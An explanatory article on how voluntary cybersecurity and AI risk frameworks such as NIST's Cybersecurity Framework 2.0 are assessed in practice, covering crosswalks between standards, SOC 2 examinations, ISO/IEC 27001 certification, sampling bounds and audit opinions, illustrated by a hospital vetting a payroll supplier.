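# How voluntary security and AI risk frameworks are assessed: audits, certifications and questionnaires

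## Voluntary frameworks and the vocabulary of assurance

A voluntary framework is a published set of practices or outcomes for managing a risk, which organisations can generally choose whether to adopt. Two of the best known are the Cybersecurity Framework, which dates from 2014, and the AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023. Both come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that writes standards and guidance but is not a regulator. NIST does not certify organisations against either framework. Customers, insurers and governments still want evidence that an organisation does what it claims, so they rely instead on accountants' reports, certificates against other standards, and questionnaires.

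Suppose a hospital wants to outsource its payroll, and a company's bid states that it is "aligned with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework". The company will hold bank details and home addresses for several thousand staff, so the hospital has to decide how much to rely on that statement. It might mean that engineers tested the company's safeguards against every part of the framework last spring, or that a manager read the document and thought it sounded like what the company already does. No rule governs the word "aligned", and a company could use it honestly in either case. The hospital wants assurance, meaning justified confidence in a claim that it cannot check directly.

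### What the two frameworks contain

NIST (2024) published version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework in February 2024. Its central part, the Core, is a list of outcomes on three levels. The top level has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Govern is new in this version and covers strategy, roles, policy, oversight and risks from suppliers. The functions divide into 22 categories, such as "Data Security" and "Incident Analysis", and the categories into 106 subcategories.

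A subcategory is the smallest unit that anyone could try to check, and some are very short. One under Respond reads, in full, "Incidents are contained". A longer one, under Protect, calls for the organisation to set, manage, enforce and review a policy on who may use which systems. People should have no more access than their work requires ("least privilege"), and no one person should control every step of a sensitive task ("separation of duties"). Under such a policy, a payroll clerk who leaves the company on Friday should not be able to open the hospital's files on Monday.

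NIST supplemented the Core with two devices for describing a particular organisation. One is the Profile, which restates the Core's outcomes for that organisation. The Current Profile lists the outcomes it is achieving "or attempting to achieve", and the Target Profile lists the ones it has chosen to aim for. The organisation compares the two, writes a plan to close the gaps, carries it out and repeats the process. It can keep several Profiles with different scopes, such as one for the whole company and another only for ransomware attacks on its financial systems. Industries can also publish a Community Profile, a shared baseline that members may use to build their own targets.

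Tiers describe how rigorous an organisation's risk management is. At Partial (Tier 1), security decisions are ad hoc and the organisation is mostly unaware of the risks its suppliers carry. Risk Informed (Tier 2) and Repeatable (Tier 3) come next, followed by Adaptive (Tier 4), where the organisation keeps adjusting its practices to new threats and past incidents. NIST does not use the Tiers as grades. It encourages organisations to move to a higher Tier when risks or legal mandates are greater, or when the reduction in risk justifies the cost. A small firm could therefore stay at Tier 2 and be using the framework as NIST intended.

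NIST suggests that a company show its Current Profile to prospective customers, and that a customer use a Target Profile to tell suppliers what it expects. The Core also includes outcomes for buyers, such as assessing critical suppliers before buying from them. A hospital that itself follows the framework therefore has to ask the payroll company for evidence.

NIST (2025) describes the AI Risk Management Framework as a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks and promoting trustworthy development and use. Like the Cybersecurity Framework, it sorts outcomes into functions, categories and subcategories. Its four functions are Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (the setting in which a system will operate and the risks that come with it), Measure (testing and tracking those risks) and Manage (deciding what to do about them). It also covers risks beyond security. For example, a secure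 hiring tool may still rank women below equally qualified men, a failure that falls under the AI framework but outside the Cybersecurity Framework.

### Why neither framework has a certificate

NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in August 2026, says that the agency does not certify or endorse products, services or implementations based on the Cybersecurity Framework and has no plans for a conformity assessment programme. Conformity assessment means any procedure that shows whether something meets stated requirements, whoever carries it out.

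NIST gives no reason for that answer, but the framework's design makes a certificate hard to define. A certifier needs requirements that two competent assessors would judge in roughly the same way, and the access subcategory does not provide one. The Core sets no time limit for closing a leaver's accounts, so a company that closes them within the hour and one that waits for a monthly review can both point to a policy that they manage, enforce and review. NIST publishes examples of how to reach each outcome, but it warns that these are not a baseline of required actions and lets each organisation decide how to measure whether the framework is working.

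The organisation also chooses its own target. A payroll company might write a Target Profile that covers only its head office, meet it in full, and have followed the method correctly. Somebody could certify that the company had met its target, but the hospital would need to read the target to judge how much assurance the certificate provided, and NIST notes that organisations generally do not make their Profiles public.

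NIST does run validation programmes for some narrow technical products, such as the software on federal identity cards. Independent laboratories do the testing, and the tests have definite results. A list of outcomes for running a whole organisation cannot be tested in the same way.

Private firms offer certification where NIST does not. ComplianceForge's *NIST CSF 2.0 Certification* advertises what the company calls a legitimate route to a certificate named "SCF Certified - NIST CSF 2.0". The assessor tests the organisation against the Secure Controls Framework, a separate catalogue that another body maintains. The assessment may be careful, but NIST has no part in it, and the certificate's name could easily lead a buyer to think otherwise. According to Modulos, which sells AI governance software, NIST does not certify organisations or products against its AI framework, and offers of "NIST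 AI RMF certification" refer to private training courses.

Some organisations have to follow frameworks that are described as voluntary. A 2017 executive order made the Cybersecurity Framework mandatory for US federal agencies, and NIST acknowledges that some companies require their suppliers to use it. The payroll company has no legal duty to follow the framework, but it may lose the contract if it does not. Some newer laws also reward organisations that follow a recognised framework.

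### One control and the ways of checking it

Assessors work with controls, which are specific safeguards or procedures that someone can test. For example, the payroll company might have a control requiring it to remove a leaver's access to all systems within one day. Unlike the subcategory it implements, this control sets a deadline, so an assessor can check whether the company missed it.

How far a customer can rely on an assessment depends largely on who does the checking. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the payroll company checks itself. Its security manager goes through the year's leavers, or perhaps only recalls that the process usually works, and reports that the control is in place. This costs little and can be entirely accurate, but without outside testing the hospital has only the company's word. In a second-party assessment, the customer does the checking, so the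 hospital sends its own staff or a consultant to look at the records. In a third-party assessment, a body independent of both does the checking. The hospital can then rely on someone with no stake in the contract, although the payroll company usually chooses and pays that body.

An assessor can examine a control's design or its operating effectiveness. A control is well designed if it would do its job when people follow it. For a control that closes the accounts of people who leave, the assessor reads the procedure and asks whether the personnel department always tells the IT department about a departure, and whether the rule covers contractors and shared passwords as well as employees. This can take an afternoon. Operating effectiveness is whether the control worked throughout a period. To test it, the assessor picks a sample of people who left during the year and compares each person's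 last day with the time at which the system closed the account. If the one employee who sends the notices was on sick leave for six weeks in the summer and nobody else sent them, an assessor who examined the design in March would find nothing wrong, while one who tested the whole year would probably find the gap, provided the sample included anyone who left in those weeks.

Accountants have their own terms for how much checking supports an opinion. In an examination, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a subject measured against stated criteria. The opinion provides reasonable assurance, which means a high level of confidence but not certainty. To reach it for the leaver control, the accountant would draw the sample, inspect the system's records and state whether the control operated effectively. Limited assurance takes less work, mostly interviews and a check for unusual patterns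 in the figures. The conclusion is also weaker, because the accountant reports only that they found nothing to suggest a problem. A hurried reader can confuse the two because both reports carry an accounting firm's letterhead.

Certification is a statement by an outside body that an organisation meets a set of requirements, usually in the form of a certificate valid for a fixed period. An accountant's report may run to many pages and list the leavers whom the company missed, but a certificate generally shows only that the organisation passed. Readers therefore have to rely on the certifier's competence, which is why accreditation exists. Accreditation is a recognised authority's formal confirmation that a certification body is competent and impartial. It does not mean that the authority has examined the payroll company itself.

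Each of these results has a scope, which is the systems, sites, period and risks that the assessment covers. If the accountant tested the leaver control on the company's email system but the hospital's data is in a separate payroll database, a clean report is accurate but of little use to the hospital. The worst outcome for the hospital is a false pass, a favourable result for an organisation whose controls do not work.

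### What the US government could learn about adoption

The claim "we follow the framework" is hard to check, even for the US government. The government designated 16 sectors as critical infrastructure, including energy, water, health care and finance, and put nine federal agencies in charge of protecting them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly asked those agencies how many organisations in their sectors use the Cybersecurity Framework.

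GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) found that none of the nine agencies had measured adoption of the framework. The industry councils for the 16 sectors had not measured it either, because they generally did not collect such information from their members. Officials said the framework's voluntary nature was one of the obstacles. Two years later, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that two agencies had developed methods for measuring adoption and two more had started to. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) reported that, by November 2021, the agencies had determined adoption in three sectors, taken first steps in four and taken no steps in the other nine.

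Even the positive answers are based on fairly limited measurements. The table shows what the agencies counted in the three sectors with a determination and in two of the sectors with first steps.

| Sector | What the agency counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defence industry | Contracts with a clause requiring a related NIST security standard | About 95% (June 2020) |
| Government facilities | Federal agencies' mandatory risk reports | 71 of 96 agencies at risk or high risk (May 2018) |
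| Water | Utilities eligible for a voluntary technical assessment | 146 of 264 had adopted the framework (October 2021) |
| Energy | Toolkit downloads, and a poll of experts at 77 companies | 2,253 downloads; 71% of respondents reported using the framework |
| Information technology | A survey of small and medium-sized businesses | 63 of 100 used it |

A contract clause records what contractors agreed to do, and the Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the department did not consistently track whether they did it. The water figure is harder to interpret because GAO also gives 146 as the number of utilities that requested and received the assessments, so it may reflect participation as much as adoption. Utilities that volunteer for a security assessment are also unlikely to be typical. GAO judged the downloads and the two surveys too weak to describe a whole sector.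 The government row is the most sobering because the framework was compulsory there and reviewers examined the results. They rated about three-quarters of the agencies at risk, partly because the agencies had not adopted elements of the framework.

According to GAO, the water utilities reported carrying out 38% of the framework's activities at the first assessment and 50% after two follow-ups. This is some evidence of improvement, though the figures are self-reported and the utilities had outside help throughout.

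GAO has since closed eight of its nine recommendations from 2018 on measuring adoption, but not always because adoption had been measured. In January 2025, the Department of Agriculture concluded that adoption in the food and agriculture sector was unknown and that companies were unwilling to share the information. GAO accepted this attempt as sufficient and closed the recommendation. For health care, it accepted a survey in which the hospitals that responded had adopted 70.7% of the framework. The recommendation to the Treasury, which oversees the financial sector, was still open in April 2025; the Treasury said it could not compel firms to share adoption data. In June 2026, GAO told the Treasury in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) that the financial sector's cybersecurity plan was out of date and still identified no way to measure progress.

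The most recent review, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024), was narrower but reached a similar conclusion. It examined four sectors' adoption of NIST's recommended practices against ransomware and called it "largely unknown". GAO made five recommendations for finding out, and by July 2026 it had closed one, for health care, based on organisations' answers in a self-assessment tool. The Department of Transportation rejected the recommendation addressed to it, arguing that a count would be only a snapshot and that it could neither verify what companies volunteered nor treat it as complete. GAO replied that even a partial snapshot gives an agency a baseline and helps it find gaps. GAO is probably right about planning for a whole sector, where rough numbers are better than none. But the department's objection applies to a buyer like the hospital, which can learn very little about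 a company from that company's unverified answer.

### Three indirect routes

The hospital can still ask for more than the word "aligned", and the payroll company has three usual ways to respond. Each tests or asks about something other than the Cybersecurity Framework itself. The reader then links the answer to the framework, often with a crosswalk, a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another.

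- **An accountant's examination.** The company hires an accounting firm to report on its controls, in the United States usually in a form called SOC 2. Depending on the type of report, the accountant tests the leaver control's design on one date or its operation over several months.
- **A certificate against another standard.** The company has a certification body audit it against a standard that, unlike NIST's framework, was written for certification. The most common one in security is ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security.
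- **A questionnaire.** The hospital sends a list of questions, one of which may well be "Do you remove leavers' access promptly?", and the company answers them itself. Some buyers ask for supporting documents, and many accept the answers as they stand.

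## How framework outcomes are mapped to testable controls

When the payroll company gives the hospital an accountant's report or a certificate, the assessor behind it worked from a document other than the Cybersecurity Framework. Someone still has to decide which framework outcomes the tested controls correspond to, and suppliers often do this themselves. For example, Phished, a company that sells security training, attests in its *NIST CSF 2.0 and ISO 27001:2022 mapping* (2025) that its security management is "fully aligned" with the framework through compliance with ISO/IEC 27001. It supports this with a crosswalk, a table that lists each of the framework's 106 subcategories beside at least one part of the ISO standard. The table's usefulness to a customer depends on what a row in it means.

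### What NIST's informative references record

NIST publishes links from its subcategories to other documents as "informative references". For the Cybersecurity Framework, these are plain crosswalks, which record only that two items are related. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024; NIST IR 8477) explains that a reader cannot tell from a bare link whether two controls are equivalent, whether one is a component or a prerequisite of the other, or whether they merely overlap. The link saves some searching, but the reader still has to study both texts.

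Many of the references come from outside NIST. Vendors, consultants and trade bodies can submit them to NIST's online catalogue, and NIST checks that each one follows the submission rules and opens it to 30 days of public comment. According to NIST's *CSF 2.0 Informative References* (2024), NIST does not test whether outsiders' mappings are correct, and a listing does not imply endorsement. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) advises readers to prefer a mapping by the publisher of the mapped document, or one whose links NIST has validated. It adds that using a reference can help an organisation comply with requirements but does not demonstrate compliance.

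SOC 2 is even harder to map to the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST's catalogue had no registered crosswalk for the SOC 2 criteria on 1 November 2026, according to Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, part of a free online library of security controls. A company that wants to link its SOC 2 report to the framework therefore has to find a mapping elsewhere or make its own.

### Five ways for two requirements to relate

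Scarfone and colleagues also describe a stricter method that borrows from set theory. The mapper treats each item as a set of contents and chooses one of five relationships between the two sets. The first two columns below give their definitions, applied to a tested control and a framework outcome. The last column follows from those definitions if the test covered the same systems as the outcome.

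| Control's relationship to the outcome | Meaning | What a pass on the control shows |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The two have the same content, perhaps in different words | The company meets the outcome |
| Superset of | The control contains everything in the outcome, and more | The company meets the outcome |
| Subset of | The outcome contains everything in the control, and more | The company meets part of the outcome |
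| Intersects with | They overlap, but each has content that the other lacks | The company meets some part of the outcome, of unknown size |
| No relationship | They share nothing | Nothing about the outcome |

The mapper must also give a rationale, which can be syntactic (how similar the wording is), semantic (how similar the meaning is) or functional (how similar the results are when people carry out the two items). The choice of rationale can change which relationship the mapper records. For example, a subcategory on managing identities in the previous version of the Cybersecurity Framework is almost identical to one in NIST's Privacy Framework, except that one has "users" where the other has "individuals" and a few words are in a different order. The two intersect under a syntactic rationale but are equal under a semantic one, as long as "users" and "individuals" mean the same thing in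 their respective documents. The hospital should care most about the functional rationale, because it wants to know what will happen to its data.

"Intersects with" is the label most likely to mislead a buyer, because it doesn't show how much of the outcome the control covers. A pass on the control is evidence about the part they share and leaves the rest of the outcome untested. If an outcome has ten elements, the label is correct for a control that covers nine of them and one unrelated matter, and also for a control that covers one of them and nine unrelated matters.

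Scarfone and colleagues recognise the problem in their rules for converting one kind of mapping into another. A computer can convert "equal", "subset of" and "superset of" into statements about how one item helps to achieve the other. It cannot convert "intersects with", which records that two items overlap but not how, so an expert has to re-examine the pair or reduce it to a crosswalk link, which records only that the items are related. NIST lets mappers score the strength of a relationship, but Keller and colleagues describe the score as subjective and optional, and NIST prescribes no method for calculating it.

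### One outcome, followed through

Subcategory PR.DS-11 of the Cybersecurity Framework reads "Backups of data are created, protected, maintained, and tested". The payroll company's backups could determine whether the hospital's staff get paid in the month after a ransomware attack on that company. A company may create backups without protecting them, for example by copying its data every night to a server that an attacker could encrypt along with everything else. It may also keep years of backups that nobody has ever tried to restore. NIST's optional examples for the subcategory, which Cloudaware's *PR.DS-11* reproduces, include keeping some backups offline and offsite and testing restores at least once a year.

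The closest SOC 2 criterion is A1.2, which covers data backup processes, recovery infrastructure and protection against hazards such as fire. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the SOC 2 criteria. Its *Mapping* (2018), a comparison of the criteria with ISO/IEC 27001 that only AICPA members can download, calls them "outcome-based" and ties them to objectives set by the company's management. The accountant therefore tests whatever control the company has designed to satisfy A1.2.

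Suppose the payroll company's control is "The system copies the payroll database every night and alerts an engineer if a copy fails." The accountant picks 25 nights, finds a successful copy or a prompt repair for each, and reports no exceptions. This is good evidence that the company creates backups and keeps the process running, but not that the copies would survive an attacker who had taken over the network, or that anyone could restore the payroll from them. Another criterion, A1.3, covers tests of the recovery plan, but a company can test a plan without restoring much data.

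A1.2 thus intersects with PR.DS-11. It adds fire protection but omits the testing of backups. Some SOC 2 reports cover neither A1.2 nor A1.3, because both belong to the availability category and only the security category is required in every report, according to Continuum GRC's *Understanding the Updated SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*.

Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* summarises control A.8.13 as information backup with regular restore tests, so the standard covers the testing that A1.2 leaves out. The summary does not include keeping a copy out of an attacker's reach, though a company may do this under other controls, such as those on access or encryption. Phished matches PR.DS-11 to A.8.13 and to A.5.37, which concerns documented operating procedures. A company could satisfy both controls with a well-documented backup routine that left every copy on the same network as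 the original.

An outcome is easier to map to controls once someone has rewritten it as a more specific statement. The financial industry has done this for PR.DS-11 in its own profile of the framework. The version in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *PR.DS 11.01* mentions verifying the integrity of backups, testing restoration, and segregating backups, for instance by disconnecting them from the network. An assessor could ask for evidence of each.

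### Why a chain of mappings loses more

Many crosswalks link SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 to the Cybersecurity Framework indirectly, through SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls. Open Security Architecture's *CP-09 System Backup*, for example, links the catalogue's backup control to PR.DS-11 in the Cybersecurity Framework, A.8.13 in ISO/IEC 27001, and the SOC 2 criteria A1.2 and CC7.5. Each link is reasonable, but being linked to the same control does not make these items interchangeable.

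The backup control shows the danger. Its basic version requires an organisation to copy its user data, system data and documentation, and to protect the copies. It does not require the organisation to test them. NIST put testing in an optional enhancement, which it recommends for systems where a failure would do moderate or serious harm. Suppose the payroll company has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, regularly tests its restores and keeps all its backups online. If someone follows the chain from A.8.13 to the basic backup control and on to PR.DS-11, the company is wrongly credited with protecting its backups and gets no credit for testing them.

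A chain can also connect two items that have nothing in common, because A can overlap B and B can overlap C without A overlapping C. For example, CC7.5 covers recovery from security incidents, and a company might meet it partly through a procedure for reinstalling a damaged server from the manufacturer's software. That procedure involves no backup of the hospital's data. Passing the first item in a chain guarantees passing the last only when each item contains everything in the next.

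NIST's own tool generates such chains automatically, and Keller and colleagues call the results non-authoritative, a starting point for the reader's analysis. They warn that even when the tool shows "equal", implementing one item does not imply compliance with the other. Two "equal" mappings do not guarantee a third, unlike equalities in set theory, because one mapper may have compared wording and another results. Scarfone and colleagues caution that each mapping reflects its makers' assumptions and purpose.

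### How far mappings of the same texts disagree

The AICPA publishes a mapping from its 61 SOC 2 criteria to SP 800-53, and Open Security Architecture has made its own. To make it, AI models rated every criterion three times independently, and a control was kept if it appeared in at least two of the three ratings. The AICPA's mapping contains 385 pairs of a criterion and a control, about six per criterion. Open Security Architecture's mapping includes 135 of those pairs (35%).

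The two mappings follow different rules, so the gap between them may not reflect a severe disagreement. The AICPA lists every related control, while Open Security Architecture dropped any control that appeared in only one of the three ratings. Suppose a loosely related control has a 30% chance of appearing in each rating, and a closely related one has a 90% chance. The two-out-of-three rule would then keep the loosely related control about 22% of the time and the closely related one about 97% of the time. If many of the AICPA's pairs are loose, this rule alone could remove most of the missing 250 without anyone disputing that the items are related. The exact share can't be calculated from the totals, so someone would have to rate the omitted pairs again under the AICPA's rule. Until then, the 35% is not an accuracy score for either mapping.

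Other differences are errors. An earlier version of Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* described criterion CC6.5 as ending people's access when they no longer need it, with "excellent coverage" from the account-removal controls in SP 800-53. The current version, which the raters worked out from the AICPA's text, describes CC6.5 as removing data and software before disposing of equipment. A company that relied on the earlier version would have mapped its control for removing leavers' accounts to the wrong criterion.

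Published mappings differ on how many of the Cybersecurity Framework's 106 subcategories ISO/IEC 27001 addresses. Phished's table has an entry for all 106, while *Cross-Framework Mapping*, a pre-computed table from the software vendor The Art of Service, has entries for 103. The vendor then had a person review the links between the two documents. *ISO 27001:2022 vs NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* reports that by August 2026 the reviewer had examined 291 candidate links and rejected 174, which left 73 subcategories with any evidence from the ISO standard.

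The lowest figure is the most credible of the three because someone checked each link and the vendor publishes the rejected ones, although it still reflects one vendor's judgement. Generous matching explains at least some of the difference. For example, Phished links the subcategory on public updates about incident recovery partly to ISO's control on threat intelligence, which is about gathering information on attackers. Even the figure of 73 includes subcategories, such as PR.DS-11, for which ISO/IEC 27001 supplies some evidence but leaves out much of what is needed.

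### Whether mappings save work

The usual argument for mappings is that they prevent duplicate effort. Keller and colleagues argue that without shared mappings, every organisation has to compare the same long documents by hand, and different people reach inconsistent results. Open Security Architecture's *Framework Mappings and Coverage Analysis for 21 Compliance Frameworks* describes thousands of organisations independently building the same crosswalks. A published mapping can narrow the search. In one of Keller and colleagues' examples, a user starts from a single requirement in a NIST standard for government contractors, goes through SP 800-53 and arrives at four of the Cybersecurity Framework's 106 subcategories.

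AI tools can further reduce the work of mapping. A draft NIST guide (2026) encourages their use and suggests giving them NIST's reference data to produce accurate crosswalks from "validated NIST relationships". The guide repeats that NIST does not check outsiders' mappings for correctness, so a user needs to know which links in the data NIST has validated.

Defenders also argue that one test can serve several frameworks. *What is the NIST Cybersecurity Framework*, by the audit firm Linford & Co, makes this argument about access controls, where it is strongest. If an accountant tests the control for removing leavers' access on a sample from the whole year, the result bears on the Cybersecurity Framework, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, and drawing the sample three times would add nothing. The match is still imperfect, because the subcategory in Linford & Co's example requires the organisation to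 audit its credentials, while the nearest SOC 2 text is a "point of focus", one of the details listed beneath a criterion.

The saving is smaller across a whole framework. Secure Controls Framework's *Supplemental Guidance* (2025) is for companies that already hold the US Defense Department's Level 2 cybersecurity certification and want "SCF Certified - NIST CSF 2.0", a private certificate from the Secure Controls Framework Council's own assessment programme. It maps NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to 250 SCF controls. The defence certification covers 92 of these, so even a company that can reuse all its results must still demonstrate the other 158, which include controls on governance, disaster recovery and the oversight of suppliers. A company that keeps its defence work on a separate network may be able to reuse the results only for that network. The 37% overlap does reduce the work, but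 it is a share of controls, not hours, and it depends on one organisation's mapping.

Reusing evidence also mainly benefits the company under assessment, while the customer bears most of the risk that a control doesn't fully match the outcome it is mapped to. The payroll company avoids gathering evidence twice whether or not its old evidence answers the new question. The hospital can protect itself by asking which control the accountant or certifier tested for each outcome it cares about, then requesting evidence for anything the test left out. For PR.DS-11, that would be the record of the last successful restore and proof that an attacker can't reach at least one backup copy.

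## Audit examinations by accountants

If the payroll company has a SOC 2 report, the hospital can see in it which controls an accountant tested. The AICPA created this kind of examination in 2011. Before then, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), suppliers often described their security in lists of controls or "Frequently Asked Questions", with no agreed criteria for an adequate description. Customers who wanted an accountant's opinion often asked for a report designed for financial statements, which was not meant to cover security or privacy.

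A full SOC 2 report contains the company's description of its system, a written assertion by its management, the accountant's opinion, and a list of the tests and their results. SOC 2 reports have no grade and come with no certificate. Accountants never use the word "compliance" in these examinations, as Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* points out, although some software vendors promise SOC 2 compliance within weeks or even hours.

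### What the company writes and chooses

Management writes the description, which covers the payroll service, the hardware and software behind it, the people who run it, and the procedures and controls they follow. In the assertion, management states that the description matches the real system, that the controls are well designed and, in most reports, that they worked throughout the period. The accountant gives an opinion on the same points, so the examination checks the company's claims about itself rather than being an open-ended search for weaknesses.

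Descriptions vary a lot in detail. For its *2024 SOC Benchmark Report* (2024), the US accounting and consulting group CBIZ studied 73 SOC 2 reports and 120 SOC 1 reports, which cover controls relevant to customers' financial statements. It found descriptions of between 7 and 88 pages. Many of its figures pool the two kinds of report, so those figures are only a rough guide to SOC 2. CBIZ warns against saying only that "a process is in place" for approving changes, because that doesn't tell the reader who approves what. The AICPA is now revising its criteria for descriptions, as O'Bannon (2026) reported in November in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*.

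Management also chooses the services and period the report covers, and which of five categories the accountant will use. The table lists the categories and the share of CBIZ's 73 SOC 2 reports that included each.

| Category | What it concerns | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protection against unauthorised access, disclosure and damage | 100% |
| Availability | Whether customers can use the system as the company promised | 75.3% |
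| Confidentiality | Protection of information that the company must keep secret | 64.4% |
| Processing integrity | Whether processing is complete, accurate, timely and authorised | 13.7% |
| Privacy | How the company collects, uses, keeps and disposes of personal information | 6.8% |

Processing integrity and privacy are the categories that companies include least often in SOC 2 examinations, even though they can matter a good deal to customers. A hospital that outsources its payroll, for example, wants the payroll company to pay staff the right amounts and handle their personal details properly. The work involved may be part of the reason companies leave these categories out. According to CBIZ, privacy adds 18 criteria, compared with only two for confidentiality.

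Even security is optional, because an accountant may report on any category alone. Leaving it out makes little difference in practice, because the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) applies the criteria used for security, called the "common criteria", to every category.

The company also partly determines how demanding the criteria are. Many of them require controls to be good enough "to meet the entity's objectives", and in a SOC 2 examination those objectives are mainly the company's own commitments to its customers. The availability category, for instance, sets no minimum level of performance, so one payroll company might promise to restore its service within four hours and another within five days, and both could receive a favourable opinion. The hospital therefore needs to read the company's commitments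 before the opinion.

### Why points of focus are not requirements

The AICPA lists "points of focus" under each criterion, which are characteristics that a company and its accountant may want to consider. Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, counts almost 300 of them under the 61 criteria. The AICPA does not require anyone to assess whether a company addresses each one. Management can adapt a point or consider other characteristics that fit the company better. The accounting firm Baker Tilly explains that the accountant then has to judge whether the company's controls meet the criterion itself.

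This flexibility lets the same criteria work for different organisations. A small company can meet a criterion on oversight with a simpler structure than a bank would need. Companies still cannot ignore the points altogether, and EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria and SOC 2* (2022) advises them to consider whether each new point applies to them.

The flexibility also weakens some crosswalks. In 2022, the AICPA responded to the growth in ransomware by adding a point of focus on identifying threats to data recovery. A crosswalk could reasonably link this point to PR.DS-11, the Cybersecurity Framework's outcome on backups. But a favourable opinion on the availability criteria would not prove that the accountant had tested anything under that point.

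CBIZ counted between 34 and 382 controls per SOC 2 report, with an average of 124. In a few reports, the accountant had matched controls to every point of focus, which CBIZ considers unnecessary. It thinks most companies can cover security with 50 to 60 controls. It suspects that generic checklists in compliance software inflate the total, so a long list may not mean that a company takes more care.

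In October 2026, the AICPA proposed a reorganisation of the SOC 2 criteria that would take effect at the end of 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

### How the accountant tests a control

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period, and lists the tests and results. About 5% of the reports in CBIZ's pooled sample were Type 1, and 76% covered twelve months, but some covered as few as three. When the AICPA launched SOC 2, there was no generally accepted minimum period. A payroll company whose process for removing former employees from its systems failed in July could therefore choose a period from January to March, and the accountant would have no reason to look at later months.

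An accountant can test a control by asking staff about it, watching them carry it out, inspecting records, or repeating the procedure independently. Asking is the weakest method because the accountant relies on the company's word. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, and other practitioners told the Journal of Accountancy that vendors' promises of fast, cheap reports pressure accountants to cut corners. An accountant who rushes an examination may rely too heavily on asking staff instead of inspecting records.

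To test whether a company removes leavers' access, the accountant samples from a list meant to include everyone who left during the period. If the list comes from the IT department's record of requests to close accounts, it will omit anyone whose departure nobody reported to IT, and those people's accounts are the most likely to be open. A list from the personnel department would include them. CBIZ's 2024 study was its first to record control failures related to the completeness and accuracy of such company-supplied information.

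### What a clean sample shows

If the accountant checks 25 employees who left and finds that the company closed all their accounts on time, the company may still have failed to do so for others who left. A short calculation shows how many failures the sample could plausibly have missed.

Let *p* be the true share of leavers whom the company missed, and *n* the number whom the accountant picks at random. Each pick has a 1 − *p* chance of being someone whose account the company closed on time, so the chance of finding no failures at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance has dropped to a chosen small value, α, which is one minus the confidence level. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = α gives:

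upper bound = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

For 25 leavers at 90% confidence, α is 0.10. The 25th root of 0.10 is about 0.912, so the bound is 8.8%. A company that missed about one leaver in eleven would still have a 10% chance of a clean sample. The table gives the bound for other sample sizes.

| Items tested, with no failures | Upper bound at 90% confidence | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.8% | 11.3% |
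| 60 | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 299 | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The 90% confidence level describes how the method performs over many samples, not the probability that this company's failure rate is below 8.8%. The formula applies only when the sample contains no failures. If the accountant finds one late closure among the 25, the 90% upper bound rises to about 14.7%.

The calculation assumes that the list of leavers is complete, that each person on it is equally likely to be picked, and that the accountant recognises a failure when they see one. Accountants may instead choose items by judgement, and then the bound is only a rough guide. The formula also assumes a very long list. For a company with exactly 200 leavers, adjusting for the list's actual length gives a slightly lower upper bound of 16 missed leavers, or 8%.

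Random sampling is fairly good at detecting long breakdowns in a control but much more likely to miss short ones. If nobody closed leavers' accounts for six weeks of the year and departures were spread evenly, about 11.5% of leavers would be affected. A random sample of 25 leavers would have only about a 5% chance of including none of them.

The bound covers how often the control failed, not how much harm a failure could do. Failing to remove a temporary clerk's access to one mailbox on time counts the same as failing to remove the access of an administrator who could copy the whole payroll database. The bound also applies to only one control in one period. A clean result on leavers doesn't show whether backups work, or whether a one-day deadline is short enough for an administrator who leaves on bad terms.

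### From exceptions to an opinion

Accountants call each failure they find in a test an exception. About 55% of the reports in CBIZ's pooled sample contained at least one, and roughly one exception in eight concerned people who had left their company. KPMG's *Reimagining controls assurance with AI* (2026) likewise identifies system access controls as a continuing source of exceptions. Some exceptions are normal, and an honest report on a company that hundreds of people have left may well include an account that was closed late.

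The accountant then decides whether the exceptions are serious enough to change the opinion, which can take four forms:

- An unqualified opinion is favourable. The accountant concludes that the description is fair and the controls met the criteria in all material respects, meaning that any remaining faults are too small to affect a reader's decisions.
- A qualified opinion is favourable except for a stated problem. The accountant might conclude that the company failed to remove leavers' access reliably but that the rest of its controls worked.
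- An adverse opinion is unfavourable. The problems are both serious and widespread, so the reader should not rely on the controls as a whole.
- A disclaimer means that the accountant gives no opinion, usually because the company could not supply enough evidence.

About 11% of CBIZ's pooled sample had a qualified opinion, so most reports with exceptions were still unqualified. This can be reasonable. If the company closed two accounts late but its system had already blocked both people from logging in, the delays added little risk. But CBIZ also found unqualified reports with eight to ten exceptions, several with many in related areas such as granting access to users. An accountant only has to explain an opinion if it is qualified, so a hospital that reads only the word "unqualified" could miss a cluster of failures in the one control it cares about.

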